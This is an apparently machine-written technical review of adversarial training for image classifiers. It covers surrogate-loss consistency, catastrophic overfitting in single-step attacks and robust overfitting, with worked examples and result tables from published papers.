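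This reasoning assumes that the attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. If the target is robust throughout the initial region, it labels every attacked image correctly, and the substitute learns to do the same. Attacks on the substitute must then fail once the region is small enough. The assumptions can therefore all hold only if the target has an adversarial example. An attacker can use the method to prove that a network is vulnerable by finding such an example, but cannot use the theorem to determine beforehand whether one exists. Chistyakova and Pautov say the assumption can be checked in practice and leave weakening it to future work.

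In tests on two ordinary classifiers of large photographs, the method succeeded on every image. Against a ResNet-50 that returned only its labels, four other attacks also succeeded on all 100 images, but the method's average $L_\infty$ change was smaller, at 0.153 compared with 0.180 for the next best attack. Against a vision transformer that returned class probabilities, two rival attacks succeeded on 26% and 79% of images.

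The theorem applies only loosely to these results. The attack used about 500 queries per image, 300 of them for the substitute's first training set, which left at most about 200 rounds, fewer than the 252 in the example above. The average change also exceeds the stated initial radius of 0.125, so either the two figures use different scales or many of the examples lie outside the region that the theorem covers. Both figures are several times larger than the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

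### The guarantees compared

| Result | Setting | Main assumptions | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mianjy and Arora, attack | Two-layer leaky ReLU networks, two classes, $L_2$ budget | A $\beta$-effective attack exists | PGD reaches about half the wrong-class probability of the best attack |
| Mianjy and Arora, training | The same networks | Linearly separable data, budget below the margin $\gamma$ | Few inputs have a $\beta$-effective attack; for slopes below 1/2, these are all clean errors |
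| Gao and colleagues | Very wide, deep ReLU networks | Weights stay near their starting point; any attack allowed | Loss under the training attack is close to the best worst-case loss nearby |
| *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* | Wide ReLU networks | The attack is taken as given | Low training loss under that attack, with polynomial width |
| Wang, Mianjy and colleagues | Wide networks in the lazy regime | Good accuracy on clean inputs | A single gradient step can fool the network |
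| Lee and Chung | Two-layer student network with a robust teacher | Exact attack, limited to the signal patch | A teacher confident on unlearnable images causes robustness to fail |
| Balcan and colleagues | Linear classifier, exact attack | Full retraining after each attack, many non-robust values | Training never converges, although a robust equilibrium exists |
| Deng and colleagues | Random two-layer networks, $L_2$ budget | Large width, small budget | PGD comes close to a local peak |
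| Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | Two players choosing inputs to random networks | Large width, penalty on outputs, no perturbation budget | Gradient steps come close to an equilibrium |
| Chistyakova and Pautov | Black-box attack on any classifier | The substitute copies all stored answers, and every attack on it succeeds | An adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds |

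## Whether minimising the worst-case surrogate loss minimises robust error

A classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss might not have the lowest possible robust error, even if every training attack found the true maximum. On some data, the worst-case logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy) can approach its minimum while an attacker can still fool the classifier on every input. This happens when an attacker can make the two classes indistinguishable, which is probably rare for photographs at the usual perturbation budgets. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* describes a separate problem, in which the attacker's loss is poorly chosen rather than the defender's.

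### Consistency and calibration

Most of this theory uses the same two-class setting as Mianjy and Arora, with labels $y \in \{+1,-1\}$ and margin $z=yf(x)$. The loss is a decreasing function $\phi(z)$, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$.

A loss is consistent if, for any data distribution, driving its average to the lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest possible value. It is adversarially consistent if the same holds for the worst-case loss and robust error. "Lowest possible" usually means the lowest that any function can achieve, so the size of the network and the number of training images don't affect it.

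Calibration is the same requirement for a single input, whose label is positive with some fixed probability. In ordinary classification the two properties are equivalent, because choosing the best output at one input does not constrain the output at any other. A convex loss has both properties if its derivative at zero is negative. The logistic loss and the hinge loss, $\max(1-z, 0)$, both meet this condition.

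With an attacker, the loss can no longer be minimised separately at each input. The regions the attacker can reach from different inputs overlap, so the model's output at one point affects the loss on every input that the attacker can move there. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, but it may not be sufficient.

### The coin-flip counterexample

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a simple case in which convex losses fail. Every label is a fair coin flip, whatever the input, and all the inputs lie within the attack budget of each other. No classifier can have an error rate below 1/2. One that always answers "positive" achieves 1/2 even under attack, because no attack can change its answer.

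Now take a classifier that outputs $+1/n$ on some inputs and $-1/n$ on the others. Whatever the label, the attacker can move the input to a point where the output has the wrong sign, so robust error is 1. But the margin there is only $-1/n$, and the worst-case logistic loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{1/n}\big)$$

The worst-case loss is 0.744 at $n=10$ and 0.698 at $n=100$, and it tends to $\log 2$, about 0.693, as $n$ grows. No classifier can have a loss below $\log 2$ on these data, because the average loss on a coin-flip label is lowest when the output is zero. The worst-case loss therefore approaches its minimum while robust error stays at 1, twice the constant classifier's.

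The example also works with ordinary classifiers. Any network whose outputs on these inputs lie between $-1/n$ and $1/n$ and take both signs has the same robust error and a loss at least as low. A network initialised with very small weights could easily meet these conditions.

### From linear classifiers to a general condition

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) was the first paper to analyse calibration against an attacker. It studied linear classifiers with weights of length 1, for which the best $L_2$ attack lowers the margin by exactly the budget, and proved that no convex loss is calibrated for them. When a label is close to a coin flip, a convex loss favours an output near zero, which places the input so close to the decision boundary that a small change can push it across. In an illustration on artificial data, 10.4%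 of points lay within the attacker's reach of the boundary after training with a shifted hinge loss, compared with 1.2% for a shifted ramp loss, which is capped.

Bao and colleagues originally also claimed that their calibrated losses were consistent. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) refuted this with data whose labels follow a linear rule, except that some are randomly flipped with carefully chosen, unequal probabilities. The rule is still the most robust linear classifier, but minimising any continuous margin loss gives a classifier far from it. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum.

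Awasthi and colleagues also proved that, for model families that include small ReLU networks, convex losses are not calibrated when the attacker maximises them, as in adversarial training. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the negative results to a weaker definition of calibration.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, objected that these papers had counted an output of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. Under that rule, logistic loss seems to fail even in ordinary classification. On a single input with a coin-flip label, the loss is lowest at an output of zero, which would count as an error rate of 1 when 1/2 is possible. Meunier and colleagues instead assigned zero to the positive class and proved that convex losses still fail against an attacker. They also identified a group of losses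 that are calibrated, and conjectured that these are consistent.

Frank and Niles-Weed confirmed the conjecture by finding a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A loss is adversarially consistent exactly when

$$\inf_t\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(t)+\phi(-t)\big) \;<\; \phi(0)$$

The left-hand side is the lowest average loss that any output $t$ can achieve on a coin-flip label. Some nonzero output, which commits to one answer, must therefore have a lower average loss than an output of zero.

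### Why shifting or clipping the loss works

A convex function's average at $t$ and $-t$ is never below its value at zero, so no convex loss can meet the condition. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{z})$, is not convex but also fails, because its average at $t$ and $-t$ is the same for every $t$. Shifting it right by 1 raises its value at zero without changing its limits at large outputs. The clipped margin loss equals 1 for every negative margin and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of $\rho$.

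| Loss | Average on a coin-flip label at output 0 | Lowest average at any output | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.693 | No |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5, approached at large outputs | Yes |
| Clipped margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the coin-flip example, the classifier with outputs $\pm1/n$ has a worst-case clipped loss of 1 for every $n$, while a classifier that always outputs $\rho$ has a loss of 0.5. Minimising the clipped loss therefore rules out the bad classifiers.

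The proof that the condition is sufficient has four steps:

1. Let the attacker move first and shift the data, within the budget, to where the lowest achievable loss is highest. A duality theorem shows that this loss equals the lowest possible worst-case loss.
2. As a classifier's worst-case loss approaches its minimum, its ordinary loss on the shifted data must do the same. The shifted inputs must also come close to having the highest loss in their allowed regions.
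3. Under the condition, an output near zero always costs a fixed amount more than the best output. On nearly all the shifted data, the outputs must therefore stay at least some distance $c$ from zero.
4. Suppose the classifier labels a shifted input correctly but errs elsewhere in the same region. The loss at the error is then higher by at least $\phi(0)-\phi(c)$, which step 2 allows for only a vanishing share of inputs. Robust error therefore approaches the error on the shifted data, which is as low as possible.

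The theorem is compatible with the result of Awasthi and colleagues, which rules out every continuous loss, including clipped ones, because their result requires linear classifiers and Frank and Niles-Weed allow any function. A real network can represent more than linear functions but not every function, so neither theorem settles what happens when its capacity is limited.

Losses that meet the condition are also harder to train with. The clipped loss is flat for negative margins, so a misclassified input gives zero gradient. The shifted sigmoid is nearly flat when the margin is very negative, which is where cross-entropy is steepest.

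### Uniqueness of the best robust classifier

A loss that fails the condition is inconsistent on some data distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) describes the previously known counterexample as a "single, atypical distribution". It shows that if the inputs have a probability density, the usual convex losses are adversarially consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't matter.

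When two classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, for example, the attacker cannot reach the middle of the gap, so a classifier can label the points there in any way without affecting robust error. Frank ignores such differences and counts two best robust classifiers as the same if every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also a best one.

Whether the best robust classifier is unique can depend on the attack budget. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves of equal width, with means 2 apart. For budgets below 1, the best robust classifier is unique, with its boundary halfway between the means, and convex losses are consistent. At a budget of 1, the attacker can move each curve by 1 so that they coincide, and the inputs then give no information about the labels. Always predicting positive and always predicting negative are both optimal, with a robust error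 of 1/2. These two classifiers are not equivalent, because many classifiers between them do worse. If the curves instead share a mean and differ in width, the best robust classifier is unique at every budget.

Frank also cites a distribution with a unique best ordinary classifier but no unique robust one at any positive budget. It is an open problem whether sufficiently regular data rule this out at small budgets. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove a related result, assuming that one class overtakes the other at a non-zero rate as an input crosses the best ordinary classifier's boundary. Within any bounded region, every best robust classifier then lies within a distance of order $\epsilon$ from the best ordinary one if that boundary is smooth, and of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ if it has corners. Two best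 robust classifiers must therefore be close to each other at small budgets. They cannot be opposites, as in the bell-curve example, but they may still differ in ways that matter for consistency.

### Bounds for classifiers short of the optimum

Consistency describes a limit that training never reaches, so a bound on robust error when the worst-case loss is slightly above its minimum would be more useful. Frank and Niles-Weed prove such a bound for the clipped margin loss. If the worst-case loss is, say, 0.01 above its minimum, robust error is at most 0.01 above its own minimum, whatever the data.

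Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives bounds that cover convex losses. They depend on how noisy the labels are after an optimal attack has moved the data. Let $q$ be the largest probability of the less likely label at any attacked input. The excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess worst-case loss, and for logistic loss the constant works out as follows:

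| Less likely label after the attack, at most | Constant for logistic loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 7.1 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 45% | 523 |

At 25%, an excess loss of 0.01 allows up to 20 percentage points of excess robust error. As $q$ approaches one half, the constant grows without limit. If a robust error of zero is possible, the constant is only $1/\log 2$, or 1.44. Frank also proves a weaker bound for data on which $q$ reaches one half but the best robust classifier is still unique. No one knows whether any of these bounds are as tight as possible.

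Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, use bounds that take account of the family of classifiers being trained, written $\mathcal{H}$. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound limits how far a classifier's error can be above the lowest in its family, given how far its surrogate loss is above the lowest in that family. For logistic loss without an attacker, the simplest version is

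$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}$$

An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.2, and halving that limit on the error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. This version of the bound assumes that the family can match the best possible loss at every input at once. Otherwise the bound includes a correction for the shortfall, called the minimizability gap. The bound applies to expected losses, so a separate argument is needed to connect them to losses on a finite training set.

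Zhong (2025) shows in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that, in the adversarial setting, no informative bound of this kind exists for worst-case convex losses without assumptions about the data. Frank's bounds rely on such assumptions. Mao and colleagues instead add a smoothing term to losses related to cross-entropy and prove $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds for the modified losses.

### Real data and measured robustness

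Labels in image datasets are rarely random, but minimising a convex loss can fail to minimise robust error even without label noise. Suppose every positive example is at 0, every negative one is at 0.1, the classes are equally common and the budget is 0.05. The attacker can then move both classes to 0.05. A classifier that outputs $-1/n$ at 0 and $+1/n$ everywhere else has a robust error of 1, yet its worst-case logistic loss again tends to the minimum, $\log 2$, as $n$ grows.

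Noisy labels can also be harmless. In one of Frank's examples, two groups of inputs lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart, and a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong. The attacker gains nothing by moving the inputs, so the less likely label still has a probability of 25% and the constant is 20.

The answer therefore depends on whether the budget lets an attacker make the classes overlap. A change of 8/255 seldom alters what a person sees in a photograph, which suggests that a classifier with very low robust error exists. Meunier and colleagues prove that if zero robust error is attainable, any loss that is calibrated in ordinary classification, including logistic loss, is also adversarially consistent. Larger budgets, ambiguous images and classes that differ only in fine detail could still make zero robust error unattainable.

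Awasthi and colleagues suggest that uncalibrated losses may explain why accuracy under attack is so much lower than clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10 this seems unlikely. The cross-entropy on a misclassified image is at least 0.69, so a network that attacks fool on half of the test images must have an average worst-case loss of at least 0.35 on the test set. If a loss near zero is possible, such a network is still far from the minimum, whereas the coin-flip problem concerns networks that have nearly reached it. Limited capacity, imperfect optimisation and too little training data are more likely causes.

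Losses derived from this theory have nevertheless done well in tests. Mao and colleagues report that their smoothed losses beat TRADES in robust and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Zhong's thesis reports a lead in every setting, giving these results as averages over three runs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack and a PGD attack on the margin. But the smoothing term could improve robustness on its own, and TRADES does not minimise a worst-case cross-entropy. Testing whether consistency caused the gain would require training the same network with the same smoothing term, once with a consistent loss and once with an inconsistent one.

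## What happens to attack strength as training proceeds

A training attack's code stays the same, but the network it attacks changes as each update lowers the loss on the images the attack has just produced. These updates may make the network robust, or they may change the shape of its loss surface so that the attack no longer finds harmful changes that still exist. Single-step attacks often fail in this way, sometimes within one epoch. Multi-step attacks usually stay strong, but late in training the robustness they produce stops carrying over to new images.

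### Early evidence of masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that single-step training has two kinds of solution. In the first, no permitted change to an image raises the loss much. In the second, which the paper calls degenerate, harmful changes still exist, but the loss curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient step misses them.

They found this curvature in a version of Inception v3, a large image classifier, that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on single-step attacks. Across 1,000 test images, a single step produced 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3 but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average length was 0.17 on the adversarially trained network and 0.10 on the ordinary one, so the single step was weaker because the gradient was misleading, not because it had vanished.

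Single-step attacks computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 made it misclassify 26.6% of images, while attacks computed on Inception v4, a separate undefended network, made it misclassify 36.3%. This is the reverse of what should happen, because an attacker who can see a network's gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot. The attacks computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against Inception v4, which misclassified 31.1% of the attacked images, compared with 39.2% when the attacks were computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

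Tramèr and colleagues responded by adding attacks computed on other networks, whose weights stay fixed, so training cannot weaken these attacks. The method improved robustness to attacks prepared on other networks, but it offers no guarantee against an attacker who can see the model's gradients and take many steps.

### How curvature defeats a single step

FGSM assumes that the loss keeps rising at its initial rate. Let $s$ be the distance along the FGSM direction as a fraction of the budget, and suppose that the loss is

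$$L(s) = 0.1 + 6s(1-s)$$

The loss is 0.1 at the clean image, peaks at 1.6 halfway through the full step, and returns to 0.1 at $s=1$. Its slope at the clean image is 6, so a linear approximation predicts a loss of 6.1 at the full step. FGSM takes the full step, so it misses the peak and returns an image with the same loss as the clean one. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget reaches the peak after two steps and stays there because the gradient is zero.

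With two classes, a loss of 1.6 means the model predicts the wrong label. But training on the FGSM image does little to correct this error, because the loss on that image is already low.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured this effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38.17% at a test budget of 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. The rise between 3/255 and 5/255 cannot be a rise in true robust accuracy, because a larger box contains every smaller one. Under PGD, accuracy was below 0.2% at all three budgets. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting, because the network has fitted images at particular distances instead of the whole box.

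The FGSM-trained ResNet-18 in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* lost its robustness in the same way:

| Checkpoint | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 81.96% | 94.26% | 42.64% | 40.30% | 41.56% |
| Last | 75.43% | 94.22% | 1.49% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

FGSM accuracy alone would have shown no change between the two checkpoints. At both, the network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. This is odd at the best checkpoint, because the other networks in the same comparison score only 51% to 54% under FGSM. Either the loss surface had already begun to curve, or the FGSM figure comes from a later epoch.

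### The case for a random start

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting and proposed a simple way to avoid it. Their attack starts at a random point in the box, takes one step and clips the result to the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean | PGD | Training time |
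|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Start from the previous batch's changes | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

On the same network and test, PGD training is 4.6 points more robust than single-step training with a random start, but takes almost six times as long. Wong and colleagues concluded that the two methods are equally effective. Their single-step robust accuracy of 46.06% matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but Mądry and colleagues' figure came from a different network and a weaker test.

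One suspected reason FGSM fails is that it always moves every pixel value to the edge of the budget, as the 16/255 step also does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by moving every pixel value in PGD's attacks to the edge. The resulting network had 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so moving pixel values to the edge is not harmful in itself.

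Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the total change on average, and a straight line approximates the loss better over short distances. If the starting point does not affect the gradient's signs, the change's typical $L_2$ length is 82% of FGSM's with a step of 8/255, 89% with 10/255, and 100% with 16/255, where the protection disappears.

At larger budgets, a random start is not enough. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a robust accuracy of 22.24% for random-start training, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Even at 8/255, success can depend on the network and on chance. Teymourian and colleagues measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 42.48% for random-start training on one 18-layer network, with little variation between runs. On another 18-layer network, the average was 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01 points, as would happen if two of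 three runs collapsed. On a wide network, the accuracy was zero.

### Which images and which norms

Some training images are more likely than others to trigger a collapse. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by the average length of the loss gradient at each image. They trained some networks on only the images with the smallest gradients and others on only those with the largest, using the same number of updates. None collapsed with a step of 10/255, but as the step grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. In a run on the full dataset, the loss surface also became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest gradients, with its peak inside the box, as in the example above.

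Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute the collapse to gradients that are concentrated in a few pixel values. They measure concentration with

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

which is roughly the number of values that matter. It is 4 for the gradient $(1,1,1,1)$ and about 1.06 for $(1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01)$. FGSM treats the two gradients identically and moves all four values by the full budget. Most of the second move therefore rests on gradient entries that are close to zero, whose signs can easily change along the way.

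In one comparison, single-step training collapsed under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 but not under an $L_2$ budget of 32/255. The attacks differed in size as well as norm. A full FGSM change to a CIFAR-10 image at the $L_\infty$ budget has an $L_2$ length of 1.74, about 14 times the $L_2$ budget, so training with the $L_2$ attack may have been stable simply because the attack was small.

Their fix uses norms between these two extremes, with an exponent $p$ between 2 ($L_2$) and infinity ($L_\infty$). Low values of $p$ prevented the collapse but gave less robustness to $L_\infty$ attacks, while values of 32 or more only delayed the collapse. The method therefore lowers $p$ when the gradient is concentrated and raises it when the gradient is spread out.

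### Straightening the loss, adding noise and adapting the step

Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalise curvature directly. Their gradient alignment method adds this term to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big]$$

The random change $\eta$ comes from the same box as the attack. If the gradient points the same way throughout the box, the penalty is zero and a single step works well. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient reverses beyond the peak, so the bracketed term reaches its maximum of 2 there. According to Huang and colleagues, the method takes about five times as long as ordinary training, because penalising a gradient requires second derivatives.

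N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes almost no extra computation. It adds random noise of up to twice the budget $\epsilon$, takes a step of size $\epsilon$ and does not clip the result, so a pixel value can change by up to $3\epsilon$. The total change typically has an $L_2$ length about 1.5 times that of FGSM, yet the method often avoids collapse. Shorter changes therefore cannot be the only reason that randomness helps. Variety probably matters too, because when the attack lands somewhere different each time, it is not enough for the network to lower its loss at a single distance.

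Huang and colleagues' method, ATAS, sets the attack's step size separately for each image. Images with large gradients get small steps and the rest get larger ones, which keeps the average attack strong. Each attack starts from the perturbation found for the same image in the previous epoch.

SORA adapts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the step, $p$ its signs and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Along $p$, the loss is approximately

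$$L(\alpha) \approx L(0) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,p^{\top}Hp$$

If the loss curves downwards, it peaks at $\alpha^* = -\|g\|_1/(p^{\top}Hp)$. Computing $H$ would take too long, but the gradient $g'$ at the attacked image reveals the curvature, because $p\cdot g' \approx \|g\|_1+\alpha\,p^{\top}Hp$. Substituting this gives

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - p\cdot g'/\|g\|_1}$$

In the one-dimensional example, a full step changes the gradient from 6 to −6. The ratio is −1, so the formula gives a step of one half, which lands exactly at the peak. The backward pass that updates the weights can also compute $g'$ with almost no extra computation.

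The practical version is less exact. It replaces the $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant and uses a running average of the ratio from earlier batches. For each pixel value, it then draws a separate step between zero and $\alpha^*$, which can be as large as $2\epsilon$. Like N-FGSM, it does not clip the result to the budget.

The two gradients can also help detect a collapse early. In one FGSM run, their cosine similarity began to fall at about batch 3,775, roughly 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

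### Single-step methods at larger budgets

Teymourian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with four of these methods at four budgets. MultiGrad suppresses weak gradient directions. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6% / 61.5% | 87.3% / 41.9% | 86.9% / 12.1% | 83.9% / 8.9% |
| MultiGrad | 87.6% / 66.5% | 80.6% / 48.2% | 73.5% / 36.7% | 74.9% / 0.0% |
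| N-FGSM | 87.4% / 66.4% | 79.1% / 48.7% | 69.4% / 37.5% | 61.2% / 29.2% |
| SORA | 87.9% / 66.9% | 79.9% / 48.6% | 72.2% / 37.3% | 67.7% / 27.1% |

(The budget comparison in the paper gives 43.3% for MultiGrad at 8/255. That is its AutoAttack score in the main results, so the table uses the PGD-10 score from there.)

All four methods produce robust models at a perturbation budget of 4/255. ATAS loses most of its robustness at 12/255, though results vary widely between runs, and MultiGrad loses all of it at 16/255. N-FGSM and SORA stay robust at every budget. At 16/255, N-FGSM is two points more robust than SORA, but SORA's clean accuracy is more than six points higher.

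SORA's main advantage is on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, where its AutoAttack accuracy is 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues stress that SORA uses the same settings on every dataset, but they chose two of its three settings on PathMNIST. Raising the constant in the step formula from 0.02 to 0.05 cut SORA's PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08%, but lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 48.73% to 39.84%.

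On CIFAR-10, SORA's step limit stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so its success there must come mainly from random variation and large changes rather than from adapting to curvature.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step attacks can also weaken during training, as the misleading PGD scores of some TRADES networks showed, but the usual problem with PGD training is overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that robust error on test images reached its lowest point soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose while the robust loss on training images kept falling. The table gives the lowest and final robust error on test images. The $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255 and the $L_2$ budget is 128/255, except for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, where they are 4/255 and 76/255.

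| Dataset | $L_\infty$, lowest / final | $L_2$, lowest / final |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% / 45.6% | 25.2% / 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% / 51.4% | 28.4% / 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% / 78.6% | 56.8% / 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% / 85.5% | 63.0% / 94.8% |

The attack kept its strength in these runs. PGD succeeded on more test images at the end of training than at the best epoch, because the network had become robust to PGD on the training images in ways that did not carry over to new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, the network becomes vulnerable to PGD on its training images as well.

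Stopping early avoids most of the damage. With it, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% published for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES themselves, its error rose from 44.1% at the best epoch to 50.6% at the end. Much of the apparent progress from newer training methods therefore came from choosing a good epoch. The lowest errors are slightly understated because Rice and colleagues picked the epoch using the test images.

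### Why robustness stops carrying over

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* attributes the decline to PGD maximizing the wrong loss. Its BETA training nearly eliminates the decline, but the many extra searches BETA runs could be the reason, rather than the change of loss. Even when each search took only five steps, the model lost just 0.4 points between the best and last checkpoints, measured by the lowest score under the paper's five test attacks.

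Lee and Chung instead blame training images that the network cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the number was 1,697. Lee and Chung argue that a network that keeps training on such images eventually memorises their irrelevant details, and that attackers can exploit this.

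To test the idea, they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones. PGD training overfitted more as the share of unlearnable images grew, which is direct evidence that the choice of images matters. The number of images and the attack stayed the same, so neither a shortage of data nor a poor attack loss explains the increase.

Their experiments with distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of another network, called the teacher, support the same conclusion. Across five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points from its peak to the end of training when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, and by 0.53 points when the teacher was uncertain. The two teachers also differed in design and training, so confidence may not explain the whole difference.

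Their theory is another reason to doubt that the attack loss is the only cause. In their two-class model, standard adversarial training generalises almost perfectly when every image is learnable, but its robust error is about one half or more when a few images are not. With two classes, cross-entropy and the margin have the same worst inputs, so switching the attack from one loss to the other would make no difference.

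This explanation fits less well with Rice and colleagues' finding that changing the network's size did not prevent robust overfitting, because larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images. Perhaps a few such images are enough to cause overfitting, as in the theory, or perhaps larger networks memorise them more easily.

A shortage of training data may also cause robustness to decline late in training. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, but none of these did better than early stopping alone. Adding unlabelled images produced more robust networks at some epochs, but the results varied widely from one epoch to the next. More data therefore helps, but the experiment does not show that a shortage of data causes the decline.

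Others suspect sharp minima, where a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply. The decline begins after the learning rate falls, when smaller updates can let the weights settle into a narrow region. Smaller updates also make it easier to memorise individual images, so the timing fits both explanations. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, which made the decline more gradual but did not stop it, and the best epoch under these schedules was worse. A clearer test would be to average the weights over many updates, which tends to produce flatter solutions, while keeping the attack, data and network fixed.

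### How much a stronger attack helps

Teymourian and colleagues used the same training setup for single-step, two-step and ten-step attacks, which allows a fair comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. PreActResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18.

| Dataset and network | N-FGSM | SORA | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 79.1% / 44.0% | 79.9% / 43.8% | 83.8% / 42.3% | 79.4% / 46.2% |
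| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 82.5% / 45.3% | 83.4% / 45.0% | 87.3% / 42.7% | 83.3% / 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 53.4% / 21.8% | 54.7% / 21.6% | 58.7% / 20.7% | 53.6% / 22.9% |
| PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 74.9% / 1.9% | 84.9% / 35.5% | 83.5% / 40.8% | 77.6% / 50.7% |

Going from two PGD steps to ten raises robust accuracy by two to five points on the CIFAR datasets and by ten points on PathMNIST, but lowers clean accuracy by four to six points. Part of the gain is therefore a trade-off, but not all of it. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, PGD-10 is 2.2 points more robust than N-FGSM with almost the same clean accuracy.

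The number of steps is also an incomplete measure of an attack's strength. N-FGSM takes one step but beats PGD-2 in robust accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, probably because it makes larger changes to the images. On PathMNIST, where single steps are unreliable, PGD-2 beats the single-step method SORA by five points. PGD-2 needs three forward and backward passes per update, compared with two for SORA and eleven for PGD-10. On PathMNIST, a second step may therefore be a better use of computing time than a more elaborate single step.

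For SORA on CIFAR-10, raising only the maximum step size from $1.5\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$ increased PGD-10 accuracy from 45.70% to 48.70% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points. Raising it again to $2.5\epsilon$ lowered clean accuracy by another 4.0 points but increased PGD-10 accuracy by only 0.66 points.

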